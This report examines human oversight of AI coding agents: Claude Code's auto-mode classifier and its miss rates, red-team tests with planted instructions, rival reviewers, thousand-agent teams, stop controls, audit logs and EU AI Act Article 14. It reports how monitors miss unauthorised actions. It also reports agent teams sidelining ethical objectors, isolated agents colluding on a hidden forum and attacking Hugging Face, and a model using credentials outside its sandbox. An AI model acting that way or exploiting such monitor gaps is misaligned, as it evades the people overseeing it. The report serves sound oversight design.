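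According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan. The exception is organisations that use Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health records. Their sessions start with manual approval, but users can switch to auto mode.

### The order of decisions

An action goes through up to four steps, until one of them settles it:

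1. Fixed rules. A user or organisation can write rules that allow an action, forbid it or send it to a person. Auto mode ignores "allow" rules that are broad enough to let any program run, because they would keep the riskiest commands away from the classifier.
2. Routine actions. Reading files and editing files in the working folder go ahead unchecked, with a few exceptions such as protected settings files.
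3. A fast filter. The classifier gives a yes-or-no answer on everything else, with instructions to block if in doubt. An action that passes runs at once.
4. Slower reasoning. If the filter flags an action, the classifier goes over the same material again and reasons step by step before it decides.

At the hospital, one fixed rule could forbid cancelling a certificate and another could send every restart to the administrator. Without any rules, the request to install the new certificate would go to the classifier, whose default instructions are to block deployments to live systems and changes to security certificates.

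When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. The person can open a list of recent blocks and allow a retry. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the person gets approval requests again until they approve one. If nobody is there to ask, as in an overnight job, the agent skips the blocked action and carries on with other work. In March, the software ended such a run instead.

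Only refusals trigger this handback. If the classifier wrongly allows the hospital's deploying worker to restart a server, nothing prompts the administrator to check the decision.

### What the classifier reads

The classifier reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and all of the agent's tool calls except simple lookups. The software removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue the classifier into a bad decision. It also removes tool results, which may contain hostile text from a file or web page. When Anthropic tried including both the explanations and the tool results, the classifier did worse at spotting actions that exceeded the user's request.

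The drawback is that the classifier can't always identify where a detail came from. If the deploying worker requests a restart of "booking-2", the name may come from the configuration or be a guess. Anthropic has since added a few specific facts to the classifier's input. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved changes to code, the software checks whether there are any and passes the result to the classifier.

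The user's words can block an action as well as permit it. If the administrator writes "don't restart anything until I say the clinic has closed", the classifier should block restarts until the administrator lifts the limit in a later message, even if the agent concludes that the clinic has closed. But the limit can be lost when the software condenses a long conversation, so a fixed rule is more reliable.

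To clear a block, the user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, "restart booking-1 at seven this evening" should be enough, but not "You can restart servers". Such an approval normally covers one action.

### Error rates in March 2026

Anthropic tested the classifier, which then ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Measure | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
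|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions | False-alarm rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's instructions | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to send data outside | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower stage can only release actions that the filter has flagged, so it reduces false alarms but also lets through some dangerous actions that the filter caught. It released about 95% of the harmless actions that were flagged, and about 11% of the flagged actions that went beyond the user's instructions. In 10,000 actions of which 10 were dangerous, it would prevent about 810 false alarms and let through roughly one more dangerous action. That is a good tradeoff for ordinary programming, but perhaps not for a hospital's live servers.

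The 17% is also uncertain. It corresponds to about nine misses out of 52, which gives a 95% interval from roughly 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier treated a related request as consent. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier accepted this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one. At the hospital, it might treat an administrator's permission to restart the test server as permission to restart the live one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

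### What a person adds

In Anthropic's August study of 1,053 testers, the classifier stopped 89% of the dangerous commands. This doesn't show that the classifier had improved since March, because the study used obviously dangerous commands, while many of the March cases depended on what the user had agreed to. Anthropic also published no false-alarm rate with this result.

The published counts show how far the two kinds of review overlapped:

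| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If a command had to pass both the classifier and the testers, the classifier would stop 937 and the testers another 6, for a total of 943, or 89.6%. Adding the testers therefore raises the share stopped by about half a percentage point.

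The testers refused 5% of the commands the classifier allowed and 15% of those it blocked. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, instead of 6. The commands the classifier missed were probably also harder for people to recognise.

These figures come from people who answered every request, mostly out of habit, so they are weak evidence about a careful reviewer who gets only the hard cases. Together, the classifier and such a reviewer would stop 94.5% of the commands if the reviewer caught half of the classifier's misses, and 97.2% if the reviewer caught three quarters. No published experiment has measured what share of the misses such a reviewer catches.

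The reviewer would also have to receive those commands. In auto mode, an action that the classifier allows runs without a request for approval, so even a careful administrator can't catch the classifier's misses in advance. Fixed rules can close this gap. For example, a rule can send every restart to the administrator, whatever the classifier would have decided.

Among the flagged real sessions that Anthropic examined, 2.4% of those in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval included a seriously harmful, unrequested action. Users chose their own mode, so the gap may reflect differences in the work they were doing.

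### Tests by outside researchers

Anthropic paid Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to test the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, its miss rate across Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks included a set that Anthropic never had access to, which makes it less likely that the classifier was merely fitted to the test. Apollo's own account, *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), gives no figures but lists questions that remain difficult for any such checker, including what counts as authorisation when a job runs for days.

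Another company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts to mislead each of several models with planted instructions. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% even without approval checks, so the result is stronger evidence of the models' resistance than of auto mode's effectiveness. The test's results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are better evidence for automated review in general. Attacks on it succeeded 19.03% of the time when it had full access and 5.83% of the time with OpenAI's automatic reviewer.

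Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) reported much less favourable results in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, the first independent evaluation. They gave Claude Code 128 routine requests, such as cancelling old jobs or restarting unhealthy services. Many of the requests were vague about the target, and each set-up contained similar items that the user had not authorised the agent to touch. In April 2026, auto mode let through 115 of 142 unauthorised actions, a miss rate of 81%.

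Part of the reason was that auto mode does not send file edits in the working folder to the classifier, and the agent made 93 of its 253 changes this way. Of the actions it did review, the classifier missed 70% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 32% of the authorised ones. Ji and colleagues stress that these rates can't be compared with Anthropic's 17%, because they designed the requests to be ambiguous. They also used a language model to label the actions, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44.

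The restart tasks most resemble the hospital's job. Auto mode blocked 13 of 40 authorised restarts and allowed 3 of 4 unauthorised ones. Even so, the agent safely completed 59% of restart tasks with checks, up from 44% without them. Across all four kinds of task, the share rose only from 30% to 33%.

False alarms at that rate would also bring the person back much sooner. A session would reach twenty blocks after about 63 harmless actions at 32%, compared with about 5,000 at 0.4%. A developer at the hospital could reduce both kinds of error by having the manager name the exact server in each assignment and by keeping live configuration files out of the working folder.

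### What OpenAI and Microsoft offer

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works in a sandbox that limits which files and networks its commands can reach. In Auto-review mode, a separate agent reviews requests to go beyond those limits instead of the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. After the 7 refusals, Codex found a safer way four times and asked the user three times. With manual approval, the user would have had 720 requests.

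The reviewer correctly refused 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overreached. It also approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. Not all of the other 0.9% are false alarms, since people often approve requests they should refuse.

The three companies' tools treat a refusal differently:

| Tool | What it reviews | What happens after a refusal | When the person takes over |
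|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | Actions that fixed rules and routine permissions don't settle | The agent looks for a safer way | After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session |
| Codex, Auto-review | Requests to go beyond the sandbox | The agent looks for a safer way or asks the user | When the agent asks, or when the software stops it after 3 refusals in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
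| Visual Studio Code, Assisted permissions | Each tool call | The software asks the person | At every call that the judge doesn't approve |

Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes the last of these, for the company's code editor. Manual approval is the default, and users who turn on the model-based judge get a warning that it can make mistakes. Sending every doubtful call to a person keeps them involved, but their workload depends on how often the judge flags actions. If it flagged harmless actions as often as Anthropic's fast filter, the person would get about 85 unnecessary requests for every 1,000 actions.

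According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the Codex reviewer also reads tool results, unlike Anthropic's classifier. It could therefore check whether the reading worker had really found a server called "booking-2", but it is also exposed to any misleading text in those results. A user can overrule a refusal, but only for one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer can refuse again.

### Shared blind spots

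Like an extra vote, a checker adds little if it makes the same errors as the agent. Suppose the hospital's manager, its deploying worker and the classifier each miss 20% of dangerous restarts. If their errors are independent, all three miss only 0.8% of them. If they always make the same errors, the two extra checks don't help and the rate stays at 20%.

Using one model in all three roles makes shared mistakes more likely. Anthropic's default classifier is Claude Sonnet 5, which is also a common choice for worker agents. Ji and colleagues ran both their agent and classifier on Sonnet 4.6, but they had no comparison model, so their experiment can't show whether this contributed to the misses. A separate role may still help when the model is the same. Trębacz and colleagues point out that the main agent is under pressure to finish the task and may treat an approval as an obstacle, while the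 reviewer only has to judge one action.

Using a different model as the checker doesn't help if both models lack the same fact. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode with an agent from one developer (GLM-5.3-Flash) and a checker from another (GPT-5.6 Luna). Of 682 tasks with a potential for harm, 14.8% ended in harm, compared with 19.7% when the same agent ran in simpler software with no approval step. Much of the remaining harm came from scripts and tools whose effects were not visible in the command, which is also a problem for human reviewers.

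Their alternative, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated copy of the system and gives the checker a short report of what changed. If the checker refuses, Caper undoes the command. Wu and colleagues tested it on 102 tasks in which a tool hid a harmful side effect. Inside Claude Code, replacing the built-in classifier with Caper cut the share of tasks that ended in harm from 62.7% to 6.9%, with the agent and the checker's model unchanged. Better evidence evidently helped far more than using a model from a second developer had.

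In a separate test, a checker that only predicted the effects also prevented most of the harm, but it blocked 62% of harmless versions of the same tasks. When given the observed effects, it blocked 1%. Wu and colleagues designed both Caper and this set of tasks, so others need to repeat the comparison. The method also can't undo effects outside the isolated copy. The hospital could use it to test a deployment script, but a restart of the live server would still take the site down.

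### Which decisions to leave to the administrator

Anthropic claims that auto mode is at least as safe as an average user who clicks through requests, and its own August study supports this for plainly dangerous commands. But in March the company wrote that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who check every action carefully, and it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

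Critics object to letting one model judge another at all. AWS, for example, warns about judging models that read the same untrusted material as the agent. Anthropic partly addresses this objection by removing tool results from what the judging model reads, while OpenAI's reviewer is more vulnerable to it. OpenAI says its reviewer doesn't guarantee security and isn't designed to stop a model that hides its intentions.

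The objection to vendors testing their own products is harder to answer. Anthropic ran or commissioned all the favourable tests of auto mode. *Ajar* (2026), a study of several defences for agents, notes that Anthropic hasn't released auto mode's source code, so outsiders can test it only inside Claude Code. Some of the study's test actions never reached auto mode's classifier because the agent's model didn't propose them. OpenAI has published the code and policy of its reviewer, which makes independent testing easier.

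The hospital can use both the classifier and the administrator. Suppose the eight changes in the certificate job are two backups, two drafts, two installations and two restarts. Fixed rules could send the installations and restarts to the administrator, who would then have four requests instead of eight. The classifier would check the backups and any command that nobody had planned for, such as one that gives more accounts access to the private key.

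## Supervising, stopping and accounting for a large team

The hospital's administrator can just about follow three workers, but teams can now be hundreds of times larger. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had coordinated more than 1,000 agents for eight days to build a prototype operating system. According to TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’*, an engineer set the task, and the agents wrote, tested and reviewed the code. Punto Informatico's *Claude Fable 5.2 progetta un sistema operativo completo* adds that they started from an empty folder and produced a system that boots on a laptop, with its own drivers, file storage, login screen and installer. Checking eight days of code for anything unsafe or unrequested is much harder than checking that the system boots, which anyone can do.

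### Who did what in a thousand-agent run

Anthropic has described in more detail how another run of this size was supervised. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026), one lead agent and 999 helpers wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours.

People did almost all their work before the run. They chose 60 statements for the team to prove and supplied the definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route and 47 smaller results from an earlier proof. They told the lead to divide the work and the helpers to ask the lead about unclear tasks. No researcher steered the team after that, though the software sent the lead 19 reminders of the time left, each encouraging it to keep going.

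Software did the checking:

- Each agent worked in a sandbox without internet access and could reach only the model, a shared code repository and a shared database.
- A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran.
- A separate monitor, which didn't work in real time, reviewed every action.
- A grader checked each finished proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step.

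The last check makes this job unusually easy to supervise, because someone who trusts Lean and has read the statements doesn't need to read the proof. Operating systems and hospital deployments have no equivalent check, only tests that cover what someone thought to test. In another Anthropic project, which had no manager agent, the engineer likewise put most of the effort into the agents' environment, so that the agents could tell whether they were making progress.

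In attempts before the September proof, agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Later, when Martin and colleagues put teams of 100 agents on one machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. Each of the 1,000 agents therefore got its own virtual machine.

*Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, says that the lead first spread the statements over groups of 16 or 17 agents. About 27 minutes later, the lead postponed 47 statements that helpers considered too hard and moved nearly everyone to ten others. As the run went on, helpers began to create subtasks and take them without waiting for the lead. For the hardest statement, about 750 helpers built a tree of 2,418 subtasks, up to ten levels deep.

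By then the team was no longer a strict star. A person who had approved only the lead's opening plan would have reviewed very little of the work that followed. Reading those 2,418 subtasks at 30 seconds each would have taken about 20 hours.

### Supervising without reading everything

Suppose 1,000 workers each take 60 actions an hour. One person who spends 30 seconds reviewing each action can check 120 of those 60,000 actions, or 0.2%.

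In supervision by exception, people review only the actions that software flags. If the software had the same false-alarm rate as Anthropic's classifier in March (0.4%), it would still raise about 240 false alarms an hour, enough to occupy two people full-time. The reviewers wouldn't see dangerous actions that the software missed, or harm that builds up from ordinary steps.

A study by Anthropic and the MATS research programme illustrates the second problem. According to Infobae's *Los equipos de agentes de IA logran más resultados que uno solo* (2026), teams beat a single agent on the business goal but scored lower on ethics in all 12 simulated tasks. In one task, a bank wanted to earn more from new loans. The single agent refused to target the most profitable customers because it recognised this as predatory lending, while the team designed a campaign aimed at low-income areas. The agents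 that searched for information or calculated projections concentrated on those jobs, and no single calculation would have looked like an exception. The gap was much smaller with Claude Opus 4.5 than with the older Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, so it may be even smaller with current models.

Sampling doesn't depend on a rule for what looks suspicious. If a share b of actions is harmful, a random sample of n actions includes at least one harmful action with probability

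1 − (1 − b)ⁿ

If 600 of the 60,000 actions were harmful, a sample of 120 would include at least one about 70% of the time. If ten were harmful, it would do so only 2% of the time. Sampling therefore measures common problems well but usually misses rare ones. It works best as a check on the software that picks exceptions. If a reviewer reads 300 random actions that the software didn't flag and finds nothing harmful, the true share is probably below 1%, provided the reviewer recognises harm on sight. With 60,000 actions an hour, that could still mean nearly 600 harmful ones.

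Adding layers of managers reduces how much each agent has to read. If every manager directs ten agents, 1,000 workers need 111 managers in three layers, and the person reads one report. Each fact in that report has passed through three managers, any of which may have left something out. Managers can also filter out objections. In the MATS study, agents that gave no thought to ethics ignored messages from those that did. UA.News' *Anthropic study points to ethical risks of AI agent teams* reports that when some agents refused to help with a proposal, others could stop writing to them and carry on. Letting workers contact the person directly is therefore more valuable in a team with several layers.

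A hierarchy does not guarantee better work. When Anthropic's Frontier Red Team had swarms of agents build video games for 12 hours, the games were bad with or without an agent acting as chief executive.

All these methods assume the supervisor can see the channels the agents use. Infobae also reports an analysis by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, of about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised forum, and over 90% of the 533 agents active at the time joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A manager agent's reports would be little help in such a case, so the supervisor also needs network records that no agent writes.

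A person can also limit the harm from errors that nobody sees in time. If a hospital group had to replace certificates on 1,000 servers, approving each installation and restart separately would take an administrator about 17 hours. The administrator could instead approve the replacement on ten servers, check their sites from outside the network, and then approve larger batches, using software to halt a batch as soon as a site fails to load.

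### Stopping halfway through a deployment

At the hospital, the team has installed the new certificate on booking-1 and restarted it. On booking-2, the deploying worker has installed the certificate and just sent the restart command. The administrator notices that the new certificate doesn't cover the address of the mobile site, so patients who open booking-1 on their phones are getting a warning. The administrator tells the manager to stop.

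The manager sends no more assignments, but other parts of the job may continue:

| What may still be active | What stops it |
|---|---|
| The deploying worker's current assignment | Cancelling that worker's run |
| The restart on booking-2 | Usually nothing safe, because the server has already accepted the command |
| An action scheduled for this evening | Deleting it from the schedule |
| A request that still awaits approval | Withdrawing it, so that nobody approves it later by mistake |

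A stop control has to reach every worker and every queue directly. Cancelling a worker in the middle of a change can leave a half-written file, so the software should let the worker finish or reverse a short step first, unless the worker is causing harm. The software should also make workers check for a stop message before each change. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar rule on agents that placed a group food order for several users. Blocking an agent from ordering until it had read its messages rescued more failed orders than running the task again.

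Withdrawing credentials works even if a worker ignores the stop, because the server then rejects its new commands. Connections that are already open may keep working until someone closes them. To withdraw credentials well, the hospital needs separate ones for each worker. If all three workers share one account with the administrator, withdrawing it also locks out the administrator, who has to repair the site.

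Developers can also train models to accept being stopped. Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, published in September 2026, requires them to accept shutdown, and to fail a task if the only alternative is to work around the rules (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and intends a revised version to guide development from 2027. Every worker would have to follow such a rule, since a manager that accepts shutdown may leave its workers running. The rule also can't replace controls outside the model. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the model behind Anthropic's large teams was tested in a deliberately weakened sandbox and still sometimes used credentials or files from outside it. It did so much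 less often than its predecessors Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, but about as often as Claude Opus 5.5.

After everything has stopped, patients using booking-1 on their phones still see warnings. The administrator has to restore the old certificate, its private key and the old configuration, then restart the server, which takes the site down for another three minutes. The administrator should use the recorded actions, not the manager's summary, to list the changes to undo. Otherwise, wider access to the private key might remain after the old certificate is restored. This fix is also temporary, because the old certificate expires within days.

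To resume, the team needs to know which steps it finished and which it only started:

| Step | State at the stop | Before the team continues |
|---|---|---|
| Back up both servers | Finished | Check that the backups are usable |
| Draft both changes | Finished, with the wrong certificate | Draft them again |
| Install and restart on booking-1 | Finished, then undone | Get a new approval |
| Install on booking-2 | Finished | Restore the old certificate |
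| Restart booking-2 | Unknown | Ask the server when it last started |

The unknown step is the most dangerous one to repeat, because a second restart would cause a second outage, while installing the same file twice does no harm. The administrator's earlier approvals should lapse, because they applied to a certificate that turned out to be wrong.

### What the manager has to save

Long jobs need saved state even if nobody stops them. t3n's *Das Claude-Kollektiv* notes that Anthropic gave its 2025 research system ways to resume after an error, because a small fault could throw an agent completely off course. Laws and Nita-Rotaru (2026), in *PANDA*, define what a manager has to keep:

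S = (P, D, O, F)

After each result, the manager in PANDA's star decides whether to revise the plan, P. If it does, it leaves the completed subtasks alone, cancels any running subtasks that the new plan doesn't need, and lets the rest continue. D is the set of completed subtasks, O their outputs and F the subtasks in progress. At the hospital, D would contain the installation on booking-2 and F the restart.

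If a worker crashes, the manager gives its subtask to another agent with the same ability. If the manager crashes, restarting the team from the beginning would lose all completed work. PANDA instead has the manager copy S to another agent as it works. That agent watches for a crash and starts a new manager from the last copy.

PANDA detects crashes by having each agent periodically send a short message to another. If no answer comes back, it asks several others to try before it declares the agent dead. With reliable connections and a period of T seconds between messages, the expected detection time is

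T × e ÷ (e − 1) ≈ 1.58T

or about 16 seconds if T is 10. False alarms are possible, and at the hospital one could leave two managers ordering restarts at once. The hospital could prevent this by letting only one manager at a time hold valid credentials.

Laws and Nita-Rotaru compared PANDA with Magentic-One, the Microsoft star from 2024. The systems answered questions that require facts from two Wikipedia pages, with ten workers running on GPT-5.4-mini:

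| Condition | Measure | Magentic-One | PANDA's star |
|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | Exactly correct answers | 42.5% | 66.5% |
| No faults, each worker has half of Wikipedia | Exactly correct answers | 25.5% | 45.5% |
| One worker always returns irrelevant text | Exactly correct answers | 45.0% | 64.0% |
| The same fault, each worker has half of Wikipedia | Exactly correct answers | 6.5% | 49.5% |
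| At least one agent crashes | Tasks that produce an answer | 0% | 100% |

Both systems are stars, so the difference under faults comes from PANDA's ability to replace an agent and keep finished work. Small differences between rows mean little, because both systems scored slightly higher in one of the tests with a faulty worker than in the matching test without one. Without faults, PANDA's mesh was more accurate than its star (70.0% compared with 56.0%) but took longer.

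Laws and Nita-Rotaru published no separate result for a crash of the manager, the most serious failure for a star. Their agents only looked things up, so if a subtask was repeated, the only harm was lost time. PANDA can also give one subtask to several agents, accept the first answer and cancel the others, which is sensible for reading a configuration but dangerous for restarting a server. The state S also contains what workers reported, so if a worker restarts booking-2 and crashes before reporting, the restart stays in F. A new manager would then order it again unless it checked the server first.

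### A record that leads back to a person

Saved state tells a team how to continue. An audit record has to explain, perhaps months later, why something happened and who agreed to it. Each entry therefore needs a link to the entry that caused it:

| Entry | What it should contain | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The person's exact words, including later limits | "Fix the certificate", and the site must stay up in clinic hours |
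| Plan | Every version, and who accepted it | Version 2, with both servers |
| Delegation | The full assignment, its sender and its recipient | "Restart booking-2", from the manager to the deploying worker |
| Approval | Who decided, when, and exactly what the screen showed | The administrator approved the installation at 10:52 |
| Action | The exact call, the credentials it used and its result | Restart of booking-2 at 11:04 |

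To find out why booking-2 went down at 11:04, a reader can start at the last row of the log and work upwards from the restart to the manager's assignment. If the only approval covers the installation, the manager assigned the restart without any person agreeing to it. Without a record of delegations, the log would show only an approved job and a restart 12 minutes later, and a reader might well assume that the approval covered both.

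The agents must not be able to edit this record. In Anthropic's hosted service for running agents, the session is an append-only log of everything that happened. A team of 1,000 agents produces many logs, so they all need the same job identifier. If several people give a team instructions, each action also needs a link to the person whose request it served. In Paliskara and colleagues' experiments, some agents overrode the requests of other people's agents. A designated leader and clearly stated priorities improved results when the agents shared a budget.

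The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and organisations that use such a system must normally keep the logs for at least six months.

### Who answers for a misleading approval

Suppose the administrator's screen showed the request "Finish the certificate installation on booking-2", and the administrator approved it without knowing that it involved a restart. The record lists the administrator as the approver, but whether it is fair to blame them depends on what they could have known.

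If the restart appeared only in the worker's log, and nothing on the screen pointed there, the administrator agreed only to an installation. Responsibility then falls mainly on whoever designed the request and let the manager write it without a check against the actual commands. If the exact commands were on the same screen and the administrator didn't read them, they share the responsibility. The hospital bears more of it if it gave them 60 requests an hour, because they could hardly have read each one carefully.

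Settling this division of responsibility beforehand is a better safeguard against everyone escaping it than putting it all on the last person to click. That would give developers and employers little reason to improve the request or reduce the workload, and the request and workload affect the outcome more than one person's effort does. The experts cited by UA.News say that companies will have to define each agent's authority, its access to information and systems, and the cases in which a person steps in. The hospital could also name the person responsible for the content of approval requests. Legal liability is a separate matter that depends on national law and the hospital's contracts with its suppliers.

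### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

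These rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. The list includes systems that sort emergency patients by urgency. Replacing a website's certificate is probably not on it, but the job can still show how far a star with an approval gate would meet the requirements:

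| The person must be able to | What the gate contributes | What the hospital would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it and notice anomalies | A view of single actions | Measured error rates, workers' records, and alerts that bypass the manager |
| Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on the system | Nothing by itself | Training, planted requests with feedback, and a limit on workload |
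| Interpret its output correctly | The action's details, if the request includes them | The evidence behind the manager's summary |
| Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The power to refuse an action | Tested backups and a way to replace the certificate by hand |
| Intervene, or stop it so that it comes to a halt in a safe state | A hold on the next action | Cancellation of all workers and withdrawal of their credentials |

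The gate helps most with refusing an action and least with preventing over-reliance. The requirement on over-reliance is also modest, since people need only be able to remain aware of the tendency, which is easier than overcoming it. Wu and colleagues' survey gave little reason to expect that warnings make reviewers more careful, so a provider could explain the danger in a manual and still have reviewers who approve almost everything. The general duty to make oversight effective should rule that out, but the article doesn't specify what miss rate would count as effective.

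For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, Article 14 also requires, with some exceptions, that at least two competent people each verify a match before anyone acts on it. An approval gate with one approver would not meet this requirement, and neither would a gate where the second approver saw only the first one's decision.

To meet the requirement for a safe halt, the developer has to decide in advance what a safe state is at each stage of the job. A button that froze the hospital's team halfway through would leave booking-1 showing warnings to patients on their phones. During deployment, the safe state is to have the old certificate on both servers while it remains valid. After it expires, the hospital needs a correct new certificate or a notice asking patients to book by telephone.
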